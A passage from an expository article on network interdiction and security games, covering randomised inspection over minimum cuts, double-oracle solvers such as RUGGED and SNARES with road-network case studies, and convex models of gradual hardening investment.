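- inspecting V: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- inspecting F: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- inspecting A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Neither side can improve on a detection probability of 0.4, so the attacker succeeds with probability 0.6. A defender who kept the old coin toss between W and V would detect an intruder on V-A only a quarter of the time.

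Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, finds it odd that the defender in this solution inspects most often where inspection works worst. Within the cut, the probability of inspecting each point is inversely proportional to the detection probability there, because every point has to be equally unattractive to the attacker.

This holds only as long as the machine stays in the minimum-weight cut. Suppose detection at the admin server, A, gets worse while everything else stays the same. At p(A) = 0.6, the defender inspects A with probability 0.571 instead of 0.5. That probability rises to 0.615 as p(A) approaches 0.5. Below 0.5, {W, V} becomes the minimum-weight cut, so the defender stops inspecting A and inspects V with probability 0.615 instead. A small change in one estimate can therefore move most of the defender's effort to another machine, even though the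 attacker's chance of success hardly changes there.

The draw doesn't have to happen once a night. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003) describes a related game in which an operator samples packets on selected links, within a total budget, while an intruder picks paths to avoid detection.

### Turning machines into edges

Washburn and Wood place their inspector on an edge, and standard maximum-flow programs also limit the capacity of edges. To use this setup for machines, we can split each machine i into an entrance node and an exit node, joined by a single edge with capacity 1/p(i). Each original edge then runs from the exit of one machine to the entrance of another and has unlimited capacity.

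The web server W becomes two nodes, W-in and W-out, joined by an inner edge with capacity 1.25. An intruder who reaches W arrives at W-in, crosses the inner edge, and leaves from W-out towards F or A. The split example network has ten nodes (two for each machine, plus s and t) and eleven edges (four inner ones and the original seven). The minimum edge cut contains only inner edges, because the original edges have unlimited capacity. Each inner edge belongs to one machine, so the cut corresponds to a set of machines.

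The trick also works if the defender can inspect the connection from W to A as well as the machines themselves, in which case that edge gets its own capacity. A machine that the defender can't inspect has p(i) = 0, and its inner edge gets unlimited capacity. Bohacek, Hespanha and Obraczka, in *Saddle Policies for Secure Routing in Communication Networks*, treat attacks on links and on nodes in one model and find that in both cases the value is the inverse of the maximum flow, with each node limited to 1 divided by its interception probability.

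### Why the paths need no list

The linear program above has one condition for each attack path, which is manageable when there are three paths. But a network with twenty layers of three machines, each connected to all three in the next layer, has only 60 machines and 3^20 attack paths, or about 3.5 billion. Washburn and Wood pointed out that their game might require listing an exponential number of paths, and that network-flow methods avoid this.

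The flow problem has one limit for each edge and one balance condition for each node, which requires the flow in to equal the flow out. After splitting, the layered network has 237 edges and 120 balance conditions. Machado and Sinotti (2004) give this derivation in Portuguese in *Conflito em Redes* and call listing all the routes onerous, if not impracticable, even on networks of modest size. One medium-sized network they used to test an extension of the game has about 58,000 routes.

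Checking a defender's strategy also doesn't require listing every path. Given the inspection probabilities, the attacker's best response is the path with the smallest total of p(i)·x(i), which is a shortest-path problem. These values can be added directly, without the logarithms used for the success probabilities in the previous section.

A flow program returns the amount of flow on each edge, but the attacker needs whole paths. The attacker can find one by following edges that carry flow from the entry point to the target, then subtract the smallest flow on that path from all its edges and repeat. Every round empties at least one edge, so the attacker ends up with at most as many paths as there are edges, even if the network contains billions of possible paths. Bohacek and colleagues describe a way to skip this step. At each node, the attacker chooses the next edge with probability proportional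 to the flow on it, which gives the same chance of passing each point. On the example network, the attacker goes from s to W or V with equal probability, then always from W to F or from V to A.

### More than one best strategy

All three cuts of the example network have two machines, so with perfect protection the defender can play optimally by tossing a coin between W and V, between F and A, or between W and A. Any average of these strategies is also optimal, such as choosing each of the four machines with equal probability, which averages the first two.

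A strategy that stops every attack at least half the time must have x(W) + x(F) ≥ 1/2 because of path W-F, and x(V) + x(A) ≥ 1/2 because of path V-A. The four probabilities add up to 1, so both sums are exactly 1/2. Path W-A adds the requirement x(W) + x(A) ≥ 1/2. The strategies that meet these conditions form a triangle whose corners are the three coin tosses, so there are no others besides the coin tosses and their mixtures.

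The defender therefore has a choice that doesn't affect the value of the game, but it can matter if the attacker makes a mistake or the attack graph is missing a real edge. A flow program won't choose well by itself. The usual method finds a cut from a maximum flow by searching forward from the entry point through unused capacity, which here gives {W, V}. Searching backward from the target gives {F, A}. Neither search finds {W, A}, the pair that also stops path W-A every time.

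The attacker still has only one best strategy, which is to choose W-F or V-A with probability 1/2 each. To prove this, let y be the probability of each path. The defender could protect W, so the attacker should use W at most half the time, which gives y(W-F) + y(W-A) ≤ 1/2. The defender could also protect A, so y(W-A) + y(V-A) ≤ 1/2. The three probabilities sum to 1, so adding the inequalities gives 1 + y(W-A) ≤ 1. The attacker therefore never takes W-A and splits evenly between the other two paths.

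Whenever the defender randomises over a minimum cut, each machine in it adds the same chance of detection, so a path that crosses the cut twice is twice as likely to be detected as a path that crosses it once. The path W-A crosses {W, A} twice, so its chance of detection above was 0.8 instead of 0.4. In equilibrium, the attacker uses only paths that cross each minimum cut exactly once.

With the detection probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, there is only one minimum cut, and each side has a single best strategy. If p(A) falls to 0.4, however, the minimum cut is {W, V}, A has spare capacity, and the attacker has more than one best strategy. The attacker enters through W with probability 0.385 and can then always go on to F, or sometimes go to A instead, as long as the total probability of going through W and then A is at most 0.154.

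A defender can identify the machines and paths that matter by finding those that appear in at least one equilibrium. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) shows how to compute them for a more general game. In the example network with perfect protection, they are all four machines and the two paths W-F and V-A.

### What the result depends on

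The detection probabilities along a path add up because the defender inspects only one machine at a time. If the defender could inspect W and A on the same night, the sum for path W-A would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which is impossible for a probability, and the true chance of detection would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Bohacek and colleagues similarly require that no single attack cover two points on the same path for their flow solution to be exact. Nehme notes that a minimum cut also solves the game with several inspections, but only under certain conditions. The k/m rule avoids this problem because one encounter with the intruder is enough when protection is perfect.

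**Each side's actual choice stays hidden until it is too late to react.** Dahan and Amin (2015), in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, describe Washburn and Wood's game as sequential, with the evader choosing a path and the inspector following, whereas Dahan and colleagues (2018) describe it as simultaneous. For the value, this matters only if the player who moves first reveals the choice itself. On the example network:

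- If the attacker sees which machine the defender inspects, some path always avoids it, and the chance of detection is 0.
- If both sides know only probabilities, it is 0.4.
- If the defender sees the path before inspecting, every path contains W or A, and the chance is 0.8.

Washburn's *Network Interdiction* (2014) separates games in which the network's user knows what the other side has done from games in which the user does not.

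The plain result assumes that **an undetected intruder always succeeds**. With the made-up step probabilities of the previous section, an undisturbed intruder instead succeeds with probability 0.36 on W-F and 0.324 on V-A. If protection is perfect, the defender should then protect W with probability 0.526 and A with probability 0.474, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.171. Choosing between W and A with a fair coin would allow 0.18, so the plain result is slightly wrong here but still a good rough guide. Targets of unequal value affect it in a similar way.

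**The basic game assumes that all routes take the attacker the same effort.** Suppose instead that breaking into the VPN server takes effort worth 0.2 of a successful attack, and that protection is perfect. The defender now protects W with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Path V-A succeeds with probability 0.6 and W-F with probability 0.4, but after subtracting the effort, both are worth 0.4 to the attacker. Dahan and colleagues show that when routes have costs and the defender can protect several links at a price, the defender may protect several links on one path, in a pattern that no single cut describes. They can still compute an equilibrium quickly by solving a flow problem with costs instead of finding a minimum cut.

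**The attacker can choose where to start and which target to attack.** If there are several entry points or targets of equal worth, the model needs only one artificial entry point and one artificial target, connected to the real ones. Machado and Sinotti studied evaders without that freedom, such as smugglers whose traffic has to match known shares of production and consumption. If four in five intruders had to come through the web server W, a defender who always inspected it would detect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of intruders, far more than 40%. A single maximum flow doesn't solve such a game directly, so Machado and Sinotti solve a series of maximum flows, lowering a limit on the total flow until it stops changing.

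An intruder has to get through only once, so any open path is as good as any other, whatever its capacity. Capacity matters to a smuggler who wants to move as much as possible through links of different sizes. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) studies an opponent who chooses at random which links to remove to reduce such shipments. Finding the best random choice is easy if the opponent can remove one link. If the opponent can remove two or more and the smuggler has to fix the paths in advance, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. In the game against an intruder, with perfect protection, drawing k machines from a minimum cut is no harder than drawing one.

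## Several protections and targets of unequal worth

On the example network, drawing the protected machine at random from a minimum cut is optimal because the database is the only target and a path's chance of meeting the defender is the sum of the chances at its machines. For many real defenders, neither condition holds. Most companies hold several things worth stealing, and a defender with two protections may place both on the same path, so the chances no longer add.

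Unequal targets can change the defender's best strategy even with one protection. Suppose the file server F also holds customer records worth 2 to the attacker, while the database is worth 1, and each attack goes for one target. The value of the game is now the attacker's expected gain, which is also the defender's expected loss. If the defender still protects W or V with equal probability, an attacker who goes for the records succeeds half the time and gains 1 on average. The defender does better to protect W with probability 2/3 and V with probability 1/3. Going for the records then gains the attacker 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 on average, and so does taking path V-A to the database. No defender strategy does better, because an attacker who goes for the records one time in three and otherwise takes V-A gains 2/3 on average, whichever machine the defender protects.

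Tsai, Yin and colleagues, in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, solve such games with a linear program that needs no list of paths. They had the Seoul subway in mind, so their defender places r checkpoints on edges. Let x(e) be the probability of a checkpoint on edge e, and d(v) the chance of catching an attacker who takes the safest route to node v. At the entry points, d is 0. For each edge e from u to v, the program requires

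d(v) ≤ d(u) + x(e).

The program minimizes the largest value of worth × (1 − d) over all targets, subject to the x's adding up to at most r. It can also include machines if each is split into an entrance and an exit. The answer is exact with one checkpoint but may not be with more, because the program adds the x's along a path.

### Two protections on one path

Suppose the defender can protect two machines a night and protects W on half of all nights and A on half of all nights. How often does that stop an attacker on path W-A? It depends on which nights coincide:

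| How the defender draws W and A | Chance of stopping W-A | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same night | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | the sum |
| Independently of each other | 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 | the product |
| Always on the same night | 1/2 | neither |

The probability of protecting each machine, called its marginal probability, is 1/2 in every row. The marginals therefore don't determine the chance of stopping a path. The exact calculation starts from the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each whole allocation, and adds up the probabilities of all allocations that touch the path. For two machines this comes to

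x(W) + x(A) − (probability of protecting both on the same night).

The sum leaves out the last term, so it can be too high but never too low. The product is right only when the draws are independent.

The overcount is sometimes harmless. In the previous section's example of imperfect inspections, an inspection catches an intruder with probability 0.8 at W or A, 0.5 at V and 0.4 at F. A defender who inspects both W and A every night catches an intruder on W-F or V-A with probability 0.8, twice what one inspection achieved. Adding the probabilities overcounts only on W-A, where the intruder meets both inspections, and the attacker has no reason to take that path. The other five pairs of machines all do worse against an attacker who chooses W-F or V-A with equal probability, so 0.8 is the best the defender can do.

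### A network that the sum gets wrong

Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, developed the additive program into RANGER, a method that solves for the marginals and then turns them into allocations. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, used a network of only four roads to show that this method can perform very badly. Three parallel roads lead from the entry point s to a target t1, worth 1. A fourth road leads from t1 to a second target, t2, worth 2. The police have two checkpoints, and an attacker heading for t2 must take one of the three parallel roads and then the fourth.

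Let a be the marginal probability of a checkpoint on each parallel road, and b the probability of one on the last road. According to the sum, the police catch an attacker bound for t1 with probability a and one bound for t2 with probability a + b. The program makes the two targets equally attractive and uses both checkpoints:

1 × (1 − a) = 2 × (1 − a − b)

3a + b = 2

The solution is a = 3/5 and b = 1/5, with a predicted loss of 2/5 at either target.

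No way of placing two checkpoints a night achieves this. On the one night in five when a checkpoint stands on the last road, the other checkpoint has to stand on a parallel road. An attacker who comes along that road would meet both, and one of them is wasted. The size of the waste depends on the pairing. If the police pair the last road with each parallel road equally often, they use each of those three allocations with probability 1/15 and each pair of parallel roads with probability 4/15. An attacker who takes the first parallel road to t2 gets through only when the checkpoints stand on the other two, which has probability 4/15, so the loss is 8/15. If the police always pair the last road with the first parallel road, the attacker gets through that way with probability 2/5, and the loss is 4/5. (Jain and colleagues give 4/5 as the least possible loss with these marginals. It is the loss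 for the worst pairing. Their own formula for the general case gives 8/15 here.)

To find the optimum, let q be the probability that the police close the last road and one parallel road at random. Otherwise they close two parallel roads at random. An attacker who picks a parallel road at random reaches t1 with probability 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, which averages (1 + q)/3. The attacker reaches t2 only in the second case, with probability (1 − q)/3 overall. The losses are equal when

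(1 + q)/3 = 2 × (1 − q)/3,

so q = 1/3, and the loss is 4/9. Each allocation that includes the last road then has probability 1/9, and each pair of parallel roads has probability 2/9.

The attacker can guarantee the same 4/9, so neither side can do better. To do this, the attacker goes for t1 with probability 2/3 and t2 with probability 1/3, always on a random parallel road. If the police close two parallel roads, the attacker expects 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/9. If they close the last road and one parallel road, the attacker expects 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

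| Defender's strategy | Stops attack on t1 | Stops attack on t2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANGER's prediction | 3/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Its marginals, even pairing | 3/5 | 11/15 | 8/15 |
| Its marginals, worst pairing | 3/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Two independent draws | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Optimum | 5/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 |

The row for independent draws uses a method from the subway study that places each of the r checkpoints separately, choosing edge e with probability x(e)/r. If the marginals on the attacker's path add up to p, this catches the attacker with probability 1 − (1 − p/r)^r. The method is easy to run, but on some nights two checkpoints land on the same road.

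### How large the error can get

If t2 is worth H instead of 2, the additive program gives a = (H + 1)/(2H + 1) and b = (H − 1)/(2H + 1), with a predicted loss of less than 1/2 however large H is. The actual loss is more than H/6. Because b is less than 1/2, the last road is open on more than half of all nights. On those nights two checkpoints can't close three parallel roads, so an attacker who picks one of the three at random gets past with probability at least 1/3. The loss is therefore at least H(1 − b)/3, which is more than H/6.

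A defender who always closes the last road, and one parallel road at random, loses t1 two-thirds of the time and never loses t2. The optimal loss is therefore at most 2/3 for every H, and RANGER's loss is more than H/4 times the optimal loss. With H = 100, the predicted loss is 0.50, the lowest loss any pairing can achieve with those marginals is 16.9, and the optimal loss is 0.66.

Tsai and colleagues prove that independent draws save at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/r)^r of the value that the best strategy saves, which is 3/4 for two checkpoints and falls towards 63% as the number grows. This guarantee covers the value saved, but a defender may care more about the value lost. With H = 100, the two targets are worth 101 together, and independent draws save 75.8 and lose 25.2. The value saved is within the guarantee, but the loss is 38 times the loss under the best strategy.

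How often this happens depends on the network. In the subway study, an early version of the additive program found the same strategy as an exact solver on 84% of 1,000 random graphs, none with more than 20 nodes. Jain and colleagues tested RANGER on parts of the Mumbai road map, with two checkpoints and three targets worth 500 on average. It was wrong in 90% of trials on a map with 45 nodes, with an average error of 215, and in all trials on a map with 129 nodes, with an average error of 250. Both errors are about half the average worth of a target. Some of this error may come from the sampling method they used to turn the marginals into allocations, since the pairing alone can change the loss considerably.

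### A limit every night or a limit on average

The four-road example depends on a limit of two checkpoints every night. If the police only have to average two, they can close all three parallel roads on three nights in five, only the last road on one night in five, and no roads on the remaining night. The average is 3 × 3/5 + 1/5 = 2, no path ever meets two checkpoints, and the loss is 2/5, as the additive program predicted. This is lower than the 4/9 that was optimal under the nightly limit. RANGER's marginals are correct for a defender whose budget only has to hold on average.

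Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, proves that this works on every directed network, extending a result of Dahan and colleagues for networks without cycles. Suppose each path must be stopped with probability at least 1 minus the sum of numbers attached to its edges. If the marginals on every path add up to at least the required probability, then some joint distribution with those marginals meets every requirement, and a single run of a shortest-path algorithm finds it. This covers targets of unequal worth. To keep the expected loss at a target of value v to at most L, the defender must stop attacks on it with probability at least 1 − L/v, so it is enough to add an artificial last edge after the target and attach L/v to it.

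Matuschke shows that deciding whether given marginals can meet the requirements is NP-complete for collections of routes that do not include every path in a network. The nightly limit also matters in computer networks, because a security team with two licences can't run three sensors tonight, even though it can average its analysts' hours over a month.

### Solving the game a few choices at a time

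If the number of protections is the same every night, the defender needs a probability for each complete allocation, and there are too many allocations to list. Jain and colleagues count about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints on a fully connected graph of 20 nodes, and about 6.6 × 10^18 attack paths. Their algorithm, RUGGED, avoids listing them all by using the double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003. The hope is that a good strategy uses only a few of the possible allocations or paths. In this method, an oracle is a procedure that finds a player's best response among all possible choices.

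1. Start with a short list of allocations and a short list of paths. Any will do.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the listed choices.
3. Ask the defender's oracle for the best allocation, out of all allocations, against the attacker's current mixed strategy.
4. Ask the attacker's oracle for the best path, out of all paths, against the defender's current mixed strategy.
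5. If either one beats what that player gets in the restricted game, add it to the list and go back to step 2. If neither does, stop.

Step 2 is a linear program. It gives each listed allocation a probability and makes the loss L as small as possible, such that for every listed path

(worth of its target) × (total probability of the listed allocations that miss it) ≤ L.

Whether an allocation touches a path is known in advance, so the program sums exact joint probabilities rather than marginals. The solver also returns a weight (the dual value) for each path condition, and these weights, scaled to sum to 1, are the attacker's mixed strategy.

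When the algorithm stops, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's among all choices, including those not listed, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must stop because every round before the last adds a new choice and there are only finitely many, though in the worst case it lists them all.

The oracles also show how close the current answer is to optimal. The attacker's best response to the defender's current strategy gains at least the value of the game, since that strategy can't be better than optimal. Likewise, the defender's best response to the attacker's current strategy holds the attacker to at most that value. The defender can stop once the two figures are close. On a fully connected network with 50 nodes, RUGGED needed about 310 rounds for the exact answer, but only 210 for an error within 1% of the largest target's worth.

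### A trace on the example network

Take the original game again, with one perfect protection and a database worth 1. Start with the allocation A and the path W-F.

| Round | Listed allocations | Listed paths | Solution of the restricted game | Defender's best response | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | W-F | A against W-F, attacker gets 1 | W, attacker gets 0 | W-F, gets 1 |
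| 2 | A, W | W-F | W against W-F, attacker gets 0 | W, attacker gets 0 | V-A, gets 1 |
| 3 | A, W | W-F, V-A | 1/2 each, attacker gets 1/2 | none better than 1/2 | none better than 1/2 |

In round 1 the defender's oracle adds W, which stops W-F. In round 2 the defender always protects W, so the attacker's oracle adds V-A. In round 3 each player chooses between two options with equal probability. This is one of the equilibria from the first section, so neither oracle finds anything better. The algorithm stops with two allocations and two paths, without ever adding V, F or W-A.

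The algorithm can take more rounds when an oracle has tied best responses. F also stops W-F, so the defender's oracle could have returned F in round 1. The attacker's oracle could then have returned W-A, which works as well as V-A against F. The restricted game with A and F against W-F and W-A also has value 1/2, but W stops both paths, so the defender's oracle returns W. The algorithm adds W, then V-A, and stops in round 5 with three allocations and all three paths.

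Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds even when the equilibrium is simple. In one of their games, both players pick a number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the largest number. But the best response to a low number is the next one up, so the algorithm works through the numbers one at a time. If the numbers have 30 binary digits, that can take about a billion rounds. Zhang and Sandholm built these games to be difficult, and note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough, even in huge games.

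### Why the best responses are hard to find

Each round of RUGGED has to solve two problems that Jain and colleagues prove NP-hard, even with one entry point and one target.

Finding the defender's best response is a form of set cover, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain every item. Each path in the attacker's mixed strategy is an item, and each edge is the set of paths that cross it, so choosing k edges that stop every path means choosing k sets that cover every item. Jain and colleagues build a network for any set-cover problem. For the items 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the network has one loop road for each set. Path 1 runs through both loops, path 2 only through the first and path 3 only through the second. A checkpoint on each loop stops every path, because the two sets cover all three items. A fast method for finding the defender's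 best response would therefore solve every set-cover problem quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for set cover.

The attacker's problem is not a shortest-path problem, because the risk of a path is not always the sum of the risks at its machines. Suppose the defender of the example network protects W and A together on half of all nights, and V and F together on the other half. Every machine has a marginal protection probability of 1/2, so adding the marginals would make every path certain to fail. But W-A succeeds half the time, because an attacker who has got past W knows that the defender is protecting V and F that night, which leaves A unprotected.

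The attacker can exploit this by choosing steps whose risks coincide, and the hardness proof uses such choices to encode a logical formula. Each clause of the formula offers three alternatives, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is false". The network is a chain of stages, with one stage for each clause and one for each variable. A clause stage has three parallel roads, each labelled with one of the alternatives, and a variable stage has two, labelled true and false for that variable. Each night the police pick a label at random and close every road that carries it. Every path has to use "true" or "false" for each variable, so the police stop it with probability at least 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2 only if the path never uses both labels of the same variable, and then its labels satisfy the formula. Finding the safest path would therefore settle whether the formula can be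 satisfied, which is another problem with no known fast method.

None of this proves that the game itself is hard. With one target and perfect protection, a minimum cut gives the equilibrium quickly for any number of protections, even though both best-response problems are NP-hard in that case. Černý, Ling and colleagues make the general point in *Layered Graph Security Games* that the difficulty of finding best responses is separate from that of finding an equilibrium. The double oracle method, however, still has to compute best responses.

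### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

RUGGED solves both problems as integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs are often fast in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Jain and colleagues tested RUGGED on road maps of southern Mumbai, with entry points along the coast and targets modelled on the 2008 attacks. The largest map had at least 10^12 attack paths.

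Two years later, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe introduced SNARES, an algorithm designed to call the integer programs as rarely as possible. The table gives the running times of both algorithms in seconds.

| Map | Algorithm | 1 checkpoint | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nodes | RUGGED | 0.9 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 33.4 |
| 45 nodes | SNARES | 1.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
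| 129 nodes | RUGGED | 6.6 | 32.6 | 486 | 3,140 |
| 129 nodes | SNARES | 2.2 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 21.1 |
| 252 nodes | RUGGED | 17.2 | 626 | 2,014 | 34,345 |
| 252 nodes | SNARES | 3.8 | 4.9 | 16.2 | 30.8 |

The last time listed for RUGGED is nine and a half hours. On random graphs with 150 nodes, RUGGED averaged 6,021 seconds and SNARES 6.5. The RUGGED times are those published in 2011, so newer hardware may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

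SNARES is faster because of two changes, the smaller of which is a better start. Early rounds of double oracle mostly deal with the most valuable target, so SNARES solves the minimum cut for that target alone, samples allocations from it, and, for each one, adds a short path that avoids it. On one set of random graphs, starting RUGGED with random allocations raised its time from 330 seconds to 435, while the minimum-cut start reduced it to 77.

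The other change is to accept a better response when the best one is slow to find. For the defender, SNARES repeatedly places a checkpoint on the edge that carries the most attack traffic, weighted by the worth of the targets, and deletes the paths this stops. This achieves at least about 63% of what the best allocation would, because a checkpoint stops no more extra traffic when added to a larger allocation than to a smaller one. For the attacker, SNARES runs a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that keeps track of which allocations already stop the path, so that it doesn't count them twice. It can still miss the best path because it keeps only one route to each node, and a slightly riskier route may share more of its risks with the rest of the path, making the whole path safer.

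SNARES calls the exact oracle when a shortcut finds no improvement, and it stops only when the exact oracles find none either, so its answers are as reliable as RUGGED's. On the same random graphs, the shortcuts alone reduced the time from 330 seconds to 4.5. The exact oracle was needed for the attacker in 16% of the rounds and for the defender in 2%.

SNARES could also handle the whole of Mumbai, a map with 9,503 nodes and 20,416 edges. These are its average times in seconds:

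| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

The problem is hardest with an intermediate number of checkpoints. With only one, there are few allocations to consider, and with fifteen the defender can probably close off most of the important paths. The researchers placed the entry points and targets arbitrarily for this test, so the times show what the algorithm can handle, but the results are not a plan for the city.

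### Later solvers

In 2024 Černý and colleagues extended the game to defenders who move. A patrol can't jump across a city, so the defender, like the attacker, chooses a path through a graph whose layers represent moments in time. If the attacker pays a fine at every meeting, the risks add up and a linear program on flows finds an equilibrium quickly, but if the first meeting ends the attack, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard.

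They show the difference with a small example. The attacker twice chooses between an upper and a lower road, while a patrol spends the whole time on the upper roads or the whole time on the lower ones, with equal probability. If the first meeting ends the attack, the attacker should make the same choice both times, because getting past the first upper road proves that the patrol is below, and vice versa. An attacker who ignored the first choice and chose again at random would meet the patrol more often. So choosing the next edge at each node in proportion to the flow, which works for the simple cut game, fails here.

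For the harder version, Černý and colleagues use double oracle with integer programs, and stop when the gap between the two oracles' figures falls below 0.001. On maps of Lower Manhattan, stopping each best-response search after one second made the algorithm up to about three times faster. The equilibria used a minute fraction of the paths, even in games with around ten billion of them. Size turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. In a model of poaching in a state park, giving the attacker more time made the game larger but sometimes easier, because a very rich spot came within reach and almost every attack went there. (Some attack graphs of company networks are nearly trees, which other solvers exploit.)

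A general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replaces the exact oracles with neural networks that learn good responses by trial and error. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a version for simulated computer networks, in which the attacker and the defender each train a new policy against the other's current mixture and add it to their list. The learned responses are approximate, so the method lacks double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, which requires exact best responses.

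If the defender's oracle misses a good allocation, the defender gets a worse strategy than it could have had, but its loss is known. If the attacker's oracle misses a good path, the calculated loss is too low, and a real attacker who finds that path can do more damage than the defender planned for.

Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, study the same contest between checkpoints and paths, except that a caught attacker loses the worth of the target. Their method avoids computing best responses by adjusting both players' strategies directly to minimise a measure of how far the pair is from an equilibrium. A neural network builds each path or allocation one step at a time, so the method never has to list them all. In their experiments, it found better strategies than the rival methods did. On the largest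 networks, however, the exact distance from equilibrium could not be calculated, because that requires an exact best response.

Tests with moving police officers show similar limits. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a common platform to compare several learning methods for intercepting a fleeing criminal. The methods had trouble with larger networks and did worse when travel times differed between roads, which most earlier work had ignored. Exact integer programs can include travel times but struggle on large networks.

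## Gradual hardening by one owner or several

In the games so far, a protected machine either stops the intruder for certain or catches them with a fixed probability. Much real security work instead makes a break-in gradually less likely as the administrator puts in more effort, for example by turning off services the machine doesn't need, adding a second login step, or changing its network address more often. Security researchers call this hardening.

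In the usual model, spending x on a node multiplies the attacker's chance of getting through it by e^(−x). One unit cuts the chance to 37% of what it was, two units to 14% and three to 5%. Each unit removes the same share of what is left, so returns diminish and the chance never reaches zero. In *Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets*, Hota, Clements and colleagues (2016) apply the formula to both nodes and edges. For example, a defender can protect a node by repeatedly changing a machine's address, or an edge by using a device that inspects incoming traffic according to its source.

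### Making the shortest path longer

An attacker has to get through every machine on a path, so the path's chance of success is its original chance times e^(−S), where S is the total spending on its machines. In the logarithmic lengths used earlier, where the path most likely to succeed is the shortest, each unit spent on a machine adds 1 to the length of every path through it. The defender tries to make the shortest path as long as possible within the budget.

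Suppose the defender of the example network has a budget of 2, and any machine they spend nothing on is certain to be compromised.

| Defender's choice | W-F | W-A | V-A | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on W, 1 on V | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 on W, 1 on A | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 on W | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss: 2 on W or 2 on V | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

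Putting two units on W leaves V-A open. Putting one unit each on W and V leaves every path at 0.37. No allocation does better, because W-F and V-A share no machine, so at least one of them gets at most 1 of the 2 units.

This is the same linear program as in the inspection game, except that every detection probability is 1 and the length of the shortest path replaces the chance of detection. The minimum cut therefore determines the answer here too. With a budget B and a smallest cut of m machines, the attacker's best chance of success is e^(−B/m). Bringing it below 1% on the example network takes a budget of about 9.2.

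If the steps succeed or fail independently, the formula is exact for any budget, because lengths add up along a path, unlike the chances of meeting several checkpoints.

### Why the defender has no reason to randomise

The strategy in the last row of the table is the kind that worked for all-or-nothing protection, but here it is worse than a fixed split. When the coin picks V, path W-F has no hardening and the attack succeeds. When it picks W, the attacker's chance of success is 0.14. The attacker's average chance of success is therefore 0.57, compared with 0.37 when each machine gets one unit every night.

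The same holds for any lottery over allocations. The defender can replace the lottery with its average, so that a machine with 2 units on half of all nights and none on the rest gets 1 unit every night. The average takes no more resources, and no path gets easier to attack, because e^(−S) is a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. A defender with all-or-nothing protection can't put half a protection on W and half on V, so the coin toss was a way to divide it between them.

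A fixed allocation also does not need to be secret, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows it and takes the best path. If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker still has to randomise. With the earlier coin toss between W-F and V-A, the defender can do no better than 0.37.

The defender's problem is also easy to solve because it is convex, so any allocation that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. It is convex because each path's length is a linear function of the spending, the smallest of several linear functions is concave, and the exponential of minus a concave function is convex.

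With the made-up step probabilities from earlier, the shortest paths initially have lengths 1.022 (W-F) and 1.127 (V-A). The defender should put the first 0.105 units on W or F to make the two lengths equal, then split the rest evenly between the paths. With a budget of 2, that means about 1.05 on W and 0.95 on A, which leaves the attacker a 0.126 chance of success. Putting 1 on each node instead leaves a 0.132 chance.

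Unequal target values shift the split in the same way. If every unprotected step is again certain to succeed, but the file server's records are worth 2 to the attacker and the database is worth 1, the defender puts 1.35 on W and 0.65 on A. Attacking either target then has an expected value of 0.52 for the attacker.

Hota and colleagues solve the general problem without listing paths. Their program gives each node v a number y(v), which at the optimum equals the length of the shortest path to it wherever there is something to lose. The entry point has y = 0, and each edge from u to v, with original length l, must satisfy

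y(v) ≤ y(u) + l + (hardening on that edge).

The program then minimises the sum of (loss at v) × e^(−y(v)) over all the valuable nodes. This sum counts the expected loss from the most likely attack on every asset, as if each asset had its own attacker. If a single attacker picks one target, the defender can minimise the largest term instead, and the problem is still convex.

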